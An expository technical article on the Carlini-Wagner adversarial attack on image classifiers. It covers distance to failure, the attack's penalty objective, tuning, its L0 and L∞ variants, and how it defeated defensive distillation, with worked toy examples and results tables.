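# The Carlini-Wagner attack and the use of closest misclassified points to measure distance to failure

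## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the nearest misclassified point

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed it to test a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded on every image. It has three versions, each using a different common measure of the size of a change.

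Each run of the Carlini-Wagner attack starts from one input, such as a photograph, and returns a similar input that the classifier gets wrong. The distance between the two indicates how close the classifier was to failing on the original. The term "adversarial distribution" has no settled meaning, but here it means the distribution that results from moving each input in a dataset to its nearest misclassified point. Running the attack on the whole dataset approximates this distribution. The returned points can be stored as a reference sample and compared with new inputs or datasets.

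### Logits, margins and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In image classification, where most of this research takes place, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses, each scaled between 0 and 1. An image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space, and a classifier assigns it to one of ten classes.

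A neural network classifies an input by computing one score per class, called a logit, and choosing the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary.

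A toy classifier with two input numbers, a and b, and two classes illustrates these ideas. Let the logit of the correct class be 2a + 3b − 1 and the logit of the other class be 3 − a − b. At the input (0.6, 0.8), the logits are 2.6 and 1.6, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The margin is the difference between the logits, which is 1 at this input. At any input, it is (2a + 3b − 1) − (3 − a − b) = 3a + 4b − 4, so the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, is the line 3a + 4b = 4.

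The margin is a difference between outputs, so it does not by itself measure how far the input would have to move to reach the boundary. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the margin at (0.6, 0.8) from 1 to 10 and the softmax probability to above 99.9%, but does not move the boundary. Terminology varies between papers, and *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the difference between logits the "logit margin" and uses "margin" for the distance to the boundary in input space. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) studies networks in which the two quantities rank inputs in the same order, a property it calls margin consistency. For those networks, the logit difference, which is easy to compute, can identify the inputs nearest the boundary.

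### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial examples predate modern deep learning. In a taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute traces demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004 (NIST, 2025).

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The resulting x + r is "the closest image to x classified as l". Several images may tie for closest, and finding one exactly is hard in general, so they used a numerical optimiser to approximate it.

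The optimiser found a misclassified image very close to the original for every network and image tested. With AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, almost invisible changes to a series of photographs caused all of them to be labelled "ostrich". On two small networks trained on MNIST, optimised changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise averaging 0.1 per pixel caused none. Errors can therefore lie close to an input in directions that random testing almost never hits, and finding them takes a directed search.

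Linear classifiers also failed in the same experiments, at average changes between 0.062 and 0.14. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) drew attention to this because many readers had thought adversarial examples were a flaw specific to deep networks.

### Measuring the size of a change

Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. The three common measures belong to a family called Lp norms. Suppose an image has four pixels, and an attack changes them by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.

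- The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.4.

The three distance metrics can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Raising all four pixels by 0.2 gives an L0 distance of 4, an L2 distance of 0.4 and an L∞ distance of 0.2, so this second change is larger than the first by L0 but smaller by L2 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner took no position on which metric is best, and noted that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

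### The error set

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the error set E as all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They write d(x, E) for the distance from an input x to the closest point in E. That point is the nearest misclassified point, and d(x, E) is the distance to failure. The distance is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong, so a classifier with 80% accuracy has a distance to failure of zero on a fifth of its inputs even without an attack.

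"Incorrectly" needs some care. Change a handwritten 3 far enough and it becomes an 8, at which point a classifier that answers 8 is right. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in use, which differ in the standard they apply to the classifier's answer at the changed input x′:

- Under the error-region definition, the answer must differ from the true label of x′ itself.
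- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it must differ from the true label of the original input x.
- Under the prediction-change definition, it must differ from the classifier's own answer at x.

All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. Otherwise they can differ, and Diochnos and colleagues showed that they lead to significantly different measures of robustness for a simple family of logical rules on strings of bits. They recommend the error-region definition, which also matches the error set. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered inputs are usually unlabelled, so there is no true label of x′ to check against, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. Ford and colleagues assume that the label carries over from x to x′. This assumption is reasonable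 for changes a person can barely see, but it weakens as the distance grows, so a large measured distance to failure should be checked by looking at the altered image.

A targeted error gives one particular wrong class, chosen in advance, as in the search for ostriches. An untargeted error gives any wrong class. The nearest untargeted error is therefore the closest of the nearest targeted errors for each wrong class, and Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, compute the distance to failure as a minimum over all wrong labels. This can require many searches, so for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes at random and kept the closest result. This can overstate the untargeted distance if the nearest class was not in the sample.

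### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the nearest misclassified point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on this formula. We can apply the formula to the toy classifier from earlier, with margin 3a + 4b − 4, at the input (0.6, 0.8), using L2 distance.

The margin at (0.6, 0.8) is 1. It falls fastest when a and b decrease in the proportion 3 to 4, at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so reducing it to 0 takes a move of 1/5 = 0.2. This move lowers a by 0.12 and b by 0.16, and ends at (0.48, 0.64), which lies on the boundary because 3 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.64 = 4. No shorter move reaches the boundary, because no other direction lowers the margin as quickly.

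In general, the distance to failure equals the margin divided by its steepness. Multiplying the logits by ten therefore leaves the distance at 0.2, because the margin rises to 10 and the steepness to 50.

The same input has a different nearest misclassified point under another distance measure. Under L∞, the most efficient change lowers both numbers equally. The margin falls by 7 for each unit that both are lowered, so the boundary is 1/7 ≈ 0.143 away. Under L0, the distance is 1, because lowering b alone from 0.8 to 0.55 is enough.

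At (0.48, 0.64) both logits equal 1.88, so the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties. To guarantee an error, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues overshoot slightly by lengthening the final change by 2%, which in this case gives the point (0.4776, 0.6368), a margin of −0.02 and a distance of 0.204. Any smaller overshoot would also produce an error, so if ties do not count as errors, there is no closest error. There is only a distance that errors approach without reaching, called an infimum, and both Diochnos and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues define distance to failure that way. The boundary point is still called the "nearest misclassified point". Counting a tie as a failure also resolves the problem. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this by calling a network robust at an input only if every wrong logit is strictly below the correct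 one.

With more than two classes, the nearest wrong class may not be the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the toy classifier had a third class whose logit was 2 below the correct one at (0.6, 0.8), and that this gap could shrink by 20 per unit of distance. The third class would then be 2/20 = 0.1 away, half the distance to the runner-up. Bastani and colleagues save time by trying only the runner-up, which in this case would give twice the true distance.

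Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the rule is an approximation for them. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) calls it first-order distance and uses it for the boundary between any two classes. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a similar ratio along a chosen direction, with an extra term for what the straight-line approximation leaves out. That term may be negligible close to the boundary. Farther away, the steepness can change more on the way to the boundary, so the estimated distance can be too long or too short.

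### Upper and lower bounds

For most networks, no formula gives the nearest misclassified point, and an exact search is feasible only for small networks. An attack returns an attack point, which is an input that the classifier certainly misclassifies but that may not be the closest such input.

An attack on the toy classifier might stop at (0.4, 0.6). The margin there is −0.4, so the point is misclassified, and it lies √0.08 ≈ 0.283 from the input. The distance to failure is therefore at most 0.283. It could be smaller, and in this case there are errors just beyond 0.2. Any misclassified point gives an upper bound in the same way. Running more attacks and keeping the closest error can lower the bound, but never below the true distance.

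Failing to find a misclassified point does not prove that none exists. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner examined, had looked strong because the attacks available at the time failed against it 99.5% of the time, but the misclassified points still existed.

A lower bound requires an argument that covers every point within some radius, including points that no attack has tried. A verifier, a program that constructs such arguments, looks for the lowest margin within the radius. If that margin is positive, the region contains no errors. For the toy classifier, a move of length r changes a and b by at most r each, so the margin falls by at most 3r + 4r = 7r, and no error can lie within 1/7 ≈ 0.143. This bound is valid but loose, because a move of length r cannot change both numbers by the full r. Accounting for this replaces 7r with 5r and raises the bound to the exact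 distance, 0.2.

Verifiers for neural networks face the same trade-off between computation and precision. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) encloses each non-linear unit of a network between two straight lines, which makes the worst case easy to compute but somewhat too pessimistic. The true distance to the nearest misclassified point then lies between the verifier's lower bound and the attack's upper bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured that interval in L∞ distance for several networks on ten MNIST digits. For networks with ordinary training, and for networks trained on adversarial examples, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound. A gap of that size does not show whether the attack missed closer misclassified points or the proven bound was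 too low.

### The robustness-perturbation curve

Distance to failure belongs to a single input. To describe a classifier over a dataset, researchers plot the share of inputs that it still gets right as the allowed size of change, written ε, grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this the robustness-perturbation curve and define its height at ε as the fraction of inputs whose distance to failure is greater than ε:

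ρ(ε) = (number of inputs x with d(x, E) > ε) / (number of inputs)

For five inputs with distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the curve starts at 80%, the classifier's ordinary accuracy, because one input is already misclassified. It drops to 60% at ε = 0.1, 20% at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 0.5. The curve never rises, because a larger ε still allows every change that a smaller one does.

In practice the distances come from attacks, which can overestimate the true distance but not underestimate it. If an attack gives 0.3 for one of the inputs whose true distance is 0.2, the measured curve is at 40% at ε = 0.2, while the true curve is at 20%. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

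*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argued for plotting the whole curve because a result at one value of ε describes only that value. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) then proved that the curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. It also gave an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under L2 but never under L∞, so which one is more robust depends on ε only under L2.

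## How the Carlini-Wagner attack searches

Carlini and Wagner begin with the problem whose solution is the nearest misclassified point. Given an image x and a target class t, they look for the change δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance, and C(x + δ) is the class that the network predicts. A standard optimiser cannot use the condition on the class directly, because the prediction changes only at the decision boundary. A small change to the image usually leaves the prediction the same, which does not show which changes would bring the image closer to the boundary.

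The L2 attack avoids this problem by replacing the condition with a quantity that changes gradually. The L0 and L∞ attacks reuse most of its parts.

### The objective

The replacement is a function f that is zero or less when the attack has succeeded and positive when it has not. Carlini and Wagner settled on

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i at the altered image x′. The difference inside the outer brackets is the target's deficit, the amount by which its logit trails the largest of the others. It shrinks as the image approaches the target class and turns negative once the target leads.

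The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, where κ is the confidence parameter, so changing the image further doesn't lower f once the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. Setting κ to zero is right for finding the closest error because f then reaches its minimum at the decision boundary. A larger κ gives a more distant image that the network misclassifies by a larger margin.

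An untargeted version needs only the margin. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) write it as f(x′) = max(margin at x′, −κ), which reaches zero when any wrong class's score equals the correct class's.

The L2 attack then minimises a weighted sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance, and the trade-off constant c sets how heavily failing to cause an error is penalised. Optimisation researchers call this a penalty method, and *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) classes the Carlini-Wagner attack as one. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a weighted sum in 2013, with cross-entropy as the second term. For a target class, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that class.

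### The objective on a linear classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section, with margin 3a + 4b − 4 and the input (0.6, 0.8), shows what c and κ do. It has only one wrong class, so the targeted and untargeted versions of f are the same. The margin at the input is 1, and it falls by 5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. After a move of length s in that direction, the objective with κ = 0 is

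s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, so the minimum lies at s = 2.5c. For c = 0.04, the search stops at a distance of 0.1, halfway to the boundary, where the classifier is still correct. At c = 0.08, the minimum reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.2, at the nearest misclassified point, (0.48, 0.64). It stays there for any larger c, because past the boundary f is flat and only the distance term changes.

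This works only because f has a floor. Without the floor, the minimum would lie at 2.5c for every c, so the search would end at a distance of 0.4 for c = 0.16 and would find the nearest point only if c were exactly 0.08.

With κ = 1, the floor lies where the margin is −1. The classifier's margin has to fall by 2, which requires a move of 2/5 = 0.4 and ends at (0.36, 0.48). The search reaches this point only if c is at least 0.16. At c = 0.1, it would stop at a distance of 0.25, where the classifier is wrong by a margin of only 0.25.

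### When some value of c gives the nearest point

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalised problem is equivalent to the original one, in the sense that both have the same optimal solution for some c > 0. This is true of the linear example, but in general f must satisfy a condition for it to hold.

Let κ = 0, and let S be the set of valid images on which the attack succeeds. Let d be the distance from x to S, which for the untargeted attack is the distance to failure. The condition is that, for some m > 0, f(x′) is at least m times the distance from x′ to S. Mathematicians call this an error bound.

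Under that condition, c = 2d/m is enough. Consider an image at some distance s < d from x. It lies at least d − s from S, since otherwise x would be closer to S than d. So f is at least m(d − s) there, and the objective is at least

s² + (2d/m) · m(d − s) = s² + 2d(d − s) = d² + (d − s)²

This is more than d², the value of the objective at the nearest point. For an image at distance d or more, the objective is at least d², and it equals d² only if the image is exactly d away and f is zero. The minimisers are therefore exactly the nearest points. Raising c further increases the objective only for images outside S. In the linear example, m = 5 and d = 0.2, so the formula gives 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08, the threshold found above.

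The argument is a case of a general theorem about exact penalties, which are penalties that give the penalised problem the same minimisers as the constrained one. *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves a result of this kind for any weight at or above the product of the original objective's maximum rate of change and the constant in the error bound. Here the squared distance changes at a rate of at most 2d among images closer than d, and the error-bound constant is 1/m. *Metric Regularity. Theory and Applications* (2015) traces the idea to Clarke, who used the distance to the permitted set as the penalty.

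The networks that Carlini and Wagner trained satisfy the condition. They consist of linear layers, ReLUs (which replace negative numbers with zero), and pooling steps that keep the largest of several values. Their logits, and therefore f, consist of finitely many linear pieces. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints*, recalls Hoffman's theorem that a system of linear constraints always has an error bound of the required kind. Applying the theorem to each piece gives a positive m for the whole network if S is not empty. But m may be small, and a small m can require a very large c.

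The equivalence can fail if f flattens out as it approaches the boundary. Suppose an image has a single pixel, δ is the amount by which it moves, and f = (d − δ)² up to the boundary at δ = d and zero beyond it. The objective δ² + c(d − δ)² has its minimum at

δ = d · c/(1 + c)

which is less than d for every finite c. With d = 0.2, c = 1 gives 0.1 and c = 99 gives 0.198. The search comes as close to the boundary as one likes but never reaches it. Taking the square root of f repairs this example, since √f = d − δ grows in proportion to the distance and c = 2d is then enough. Wang describes the same remedy for degenerate problems in general, where the exact penalty is a fractional power of the original one.

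Exactness also concerns the global minimum, and Wang warns that an exactly penalised problem may have additional local minima that violate the original constraint. In an attack, such a minimum is an image that the network still classifies correctly, but any small change to it raises the objective. Gradient descent can stop there even if c is large enough in theory.

### Keeping pixels valid

An optimiser that adjusts δ freely may push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of preventing this:

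- Projected gradient descent clips every pixel back into range after each step. This disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the variable leave the range but clips it before computing f. If a variable drifts far outside, its slope becomes zero and the optimiser has no reason to bring it back.
- A change of variables replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number.

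They adopted the change of variables. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every w gives a pixel between 0 and 1. The complete L2 attack therefore searches for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

In the toy example, the input (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to w ≈ (0.203, 0.693), and the nearest misclassified point (0.48, 0.64) to w ≈ (−0.040, 0.288).

Pixels that are exactly black or white correspond to an infinite w. The released code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), avoids this by shrinking the pixel range very slightly before converting pixel values to w. A black pixel then starts at w ≈ −7.6, where tanh is almost flat, so its brightness is initially about a million times less sensitive to w than a mid-grey pixel's. MNIST images are mostly black, so this affects most of their pixels.

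The choice of method made little difference. On MNIST with a random target class, the best-performing f gave a mean L2 distance of 3.47 with the change of variables, 4.11 with clipped descent and 3.41 with projected descent.

### Running the optimiser and choosing c

For each value of c, Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good images, but more slowly. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, though in 92% of cases it was within 5% of its final result after 1,000.

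The constant c has to be found separately for each image because d and m vary. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. Judging by the bound 2d/m, this may be because the threshold is higher when a network's errors are more distant or its margin falls more slowly.

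Gradient descent only moves downhill from its current point, so c affects the path it takes, even though in theory any c above the threshold will do. If c is very large, the distance term has almost no influence until the image crosses the boundary, so the search follows the steepest decrease in f, even if this leads to a distant part of the boundary. After the crossing, f is flat and the distance term pulls the image back, but only to the nearest point on that part of the boundary. A smaller c keeps the image near its starting point throughout, which gives the search more chance to turn towards a closer error.

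Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on MNIST with values of c between 0.01 and 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but returned more distant images. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The distance to the image found with this c was within 5% of the smallest distance found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The true nearest misclassified image may be closer than any the attack found.

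The released code finds c by a modified binary search. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. On the toy classifier, if every run reached its minimum exactly and a tie counted as an error, the search would go as follows:

| Run | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
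| 1 | 0.001 | Too small |
| 2 | 0.01 | Too small |
| 3 | 0.1 | Error found |
| 4 | 0.055 | Too small |
| 5 | 0.0775 | Too small |
| 6 | 0.0888 | Error found |
| 7 | 0.0831 | Error found |
| 8 | 0.0803 | Error found |
| 9 | 0.0789 | Too small |

By default, the attack makes nine runs, or 90,000 gradient steps, for one image and one target. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 runs, or 200,000 steps. The code checks the image after every step and keeps the closest misclassified one from any run, so it can return an image that the optimiser later moved away from. If κ is above zero, an image counts only if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

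Users often cut this search short. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time. The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch fixes c at 1 by default and takes 50 steps. If an image's threshold is above 1, this setting can miss an error that the full search would find. Two "Carlini-Wagner" distances may therefore differ only because of their settings.

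### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of their paper, they reported that restarts shortened the average distance by 12%. The released L2 code has no random restarts and begins each run at the original image.

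The optimiser treats brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner finish by rounding each pixel to the nearest level. With κ = 0 the attack point lies almost on the decision boundary, and rounding can push it back to the correct side. If that happens, they search nearby images with whole-number pixel values, changing one pixel at a time. This search never failed in their experiments.

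In the toy example, the original point (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to levels 153 and 204. The nearest misclassified point (0.48, 0.64) corresponds to 122.4 and 163.2, which round to 122 and 163. The rounded point has a margin of about −0.008, so it is still misclassified, and its distance from the original is 0.2016 instead of 0.2. Levels 123 and 164 would have given a margin of about +0.02, and the classifier would have classified that point correctly.

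### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner chose f by testing seven functions on 1,000 random MNIST instances. The table gives the results for a random target class with the change of variables. Each mean covers only successful attacks.

| Function | What it measures | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | The target's deficit in probability, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
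| f3 | A smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | How far the target's probability falls short of one half, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | The logarithm of the target's probability, shifted | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | The target's deficit in logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | A smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The final attack uses f6, with the cut-off moved from zero to −κ. The lower mean distance for f2 is misleading because f2 failed on more than half of the instances, which were probably the harder ones. These distances come from a separate experiment and are not comparable with the main results below.

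Two of the paper's formulas do not meet its requirement that f be zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. f1 is one minus the cross-entropy, which is negative when the target's probability is low, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The first version of the paper used the correct class in this formula, which made the sign right, and the sign was apparently left unchanged when the target class replaced it. f5 is −log(2p − 2), where p is the target's probability. Since p is at most 1, 2p − 2 is never positive and has no real logarithm. The obvious corrections would make f1 and f5 identical apart from a constant, yet their measured distances differ, so it is unclear which functions produced those results.

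Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of the probability-based functions to the shape of the softmax. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. In a two-class network with a margin of 20, for example, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and lowering the margin by one raises it by only a few billionths. At the boundary, the probability rises at a rate of about 0.25 per unit decrease in margin.

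On such a curve, a c large enough for the search to leave the original image is far too large near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured average slopes of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, and the average c for f4 was a million. Logits avoid this problem because their slope stays roughly constant.

Carlini and Wagner also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objective functions. That fits the first version of the paper, where cross-entropy gave the longest mean distance, but in the final table f2, f3 and f4 do worse because they fail so often.

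### The L0 attack

The L0 distance jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner work around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly and ruling out pixels as they go:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
2. For each of these pixels, multiply its change by the slope of f with respect to it. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the error.
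3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

On the toy classifier, the L2 attack lowers a by 0.12 and b by 0.16. These changes reduce the margin by 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 and 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, respectively. Because a contributes less, the L0 attack freezes it. The second L2 run can change only b, which it lowers by 0.25, to 0.55. Freezing b as well would leave nothing to change, so the L0 attack returns (0.6, 0.55), with an L0 distance of 1.

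Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of slope, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large in Carlini and Wagner's tests. To save time, each run starts from the previous solution. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, also saves time by freezing several low-contribution pixels per round. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so the final set of changeable pixels may be larger than another set that would have worked, even if every pixel in it is necessary.

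### The L∞ attack

The gradient of the L∞ distance is nonzero only for the pixel that has changed most. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. Gradient descent reduces the first change but can increase the second, which then becomes the largest, and the two keep alternating.

Carlini and Wagner replace the L∞ distance with a penalty equal to the total amount by which pixel changes exceed a threshold τ, so it restrains all the large changes at once. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and run the attack again from the previous solution. They stop when some change remains above τ. For both the L0 and L∞ attacks, they find c by starting with a very low value and doubling it until the attack works.

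For the toy classifier, the nearest error under L∞ is 1/7 ≈ 0.143 away. After 18 reductions, the threshold is 0.150 and the attack can still succeed. It cannot succeed at the next value, 0.135, which is less than the distance to the nearest error, so the search stops with a largest change between 0.143 and 0.150. Even if every run were perfect, steps of 10% could leave the result up to about 11% above the true distance.

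### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on three networks. They trained one on MNIST to 99.5% accuracy and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to 80% accuracy. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, an existing network whose top five predictions included the correct class 96% of the time. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

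Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with DeepFool, which applies the linear formula repeatedly, and with two gradient-sign attacks, which shift every pixel in the direction given by the slope of the loss, in one step or many. For L0, they compared them with JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels a few at a time. The JSMA-Z variant computes influence from logits, and JSMA-F computes it from probabilities. The table shows mean untargeted distances. For the Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these come from attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

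| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 | Failed |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 17 | 25 | Failed |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

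The gain is clearest for the L2 attack, which found errors on CIFAR-10 at a mean distance of 0.17, a fifth of DeepFool's 0.85. The 0.17 mean includes a distance of zero for each image that the network already misclassified. If those images made up a fifth of the 1,000 tested, as the network's 80% accuracy suggests, the mean over the rest is about 0.21.

The L∞ results are closer together. In Carlini and Wagner's table, iterative gradient sign did better than their attack on CIFAR-10, with a mean distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, although they wrote in their abstract that their attacks were "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. Both distances are only about two of the 256 brightness levels.

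The L∞ attack had a larger advantage when it had to reach a particular class. For random targets on CIFAR-10, it always succeeded, with a mean distortion of 0.013. Iterative gradient sign had a mean distortion of 0.014, and the one-step version succeeded only 51% of the time. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack's mean distortion for the hardest of 100 sampled targets was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for iterative gradient sign.

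The choice of target mattered even more under L0. On ImageNet, changing 48 of about 89,000 pixels was enough on average to cause a misclassification, but reaching the hardest sampled target required changing 5,200.

These gains required more computing time. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### Defensive distillation

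Carlini and Wagner designed the attacks to test defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced. The defence divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax computes probabilities. At T = 100, the toy classifier's probabilities of 73% and 27% become 50.25% and 49.75%.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes the procedure. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner add the last step, using the second network at temperature T = 1.

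The original tests used JSMA on two networks. Its success rate fell to 0.5% on one and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the other, while the networks' accuracy changed by less than 1.37 percentage points. The slopes that attacks rely on also shrank as the temperature rose, so the network seemed to have become less sensitive to its input.

The slopes had shrunk because distillation made the logits larger, not because the network had become more robust. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner compared the summed absolute values of the logits, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At T = 1, these large logits are no longer divided, so the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class.

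Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100, for example, lowers the probability of the wrong class to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ without moving the boundary. In the distilled networks, the probabilities of the wrong classes were usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them and their slopes to zero. DeepFool, JSMA-F and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues then had no direction to follow.

JSMA-Z uses logits, so its gradients do not vanish, but it still failed because it gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even for a class whose logit is too low for the change to affect the prediction. Larger logits magnify these irrelevant changes, so the attack rejects pixels that would have helped.

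In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence with a small change to JSMA. They divided the logits by T before computing the probabilities that the attack uses. On a distilled MNIST network with T = 100, the modified attack reached the target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

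The L2 attack doesn't need this repair. It works on logits, and if the logits grow by a factor of 100, the search for c can settle on a value 100 times smaller. For the enlarged toy classifier, the threshold falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the optimum stays at (0.48, 0.64).

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. The mean untargeted L2 distance rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the defence as adding almost no value. The CIFAR-10 distance roughly doubled, but it was still less than half the distance DeepFool needed against the undefended network. The defence also had little effect on L0 distance, whose mean rose from 5.9 to 7.4 pixels on CIFAR-10.

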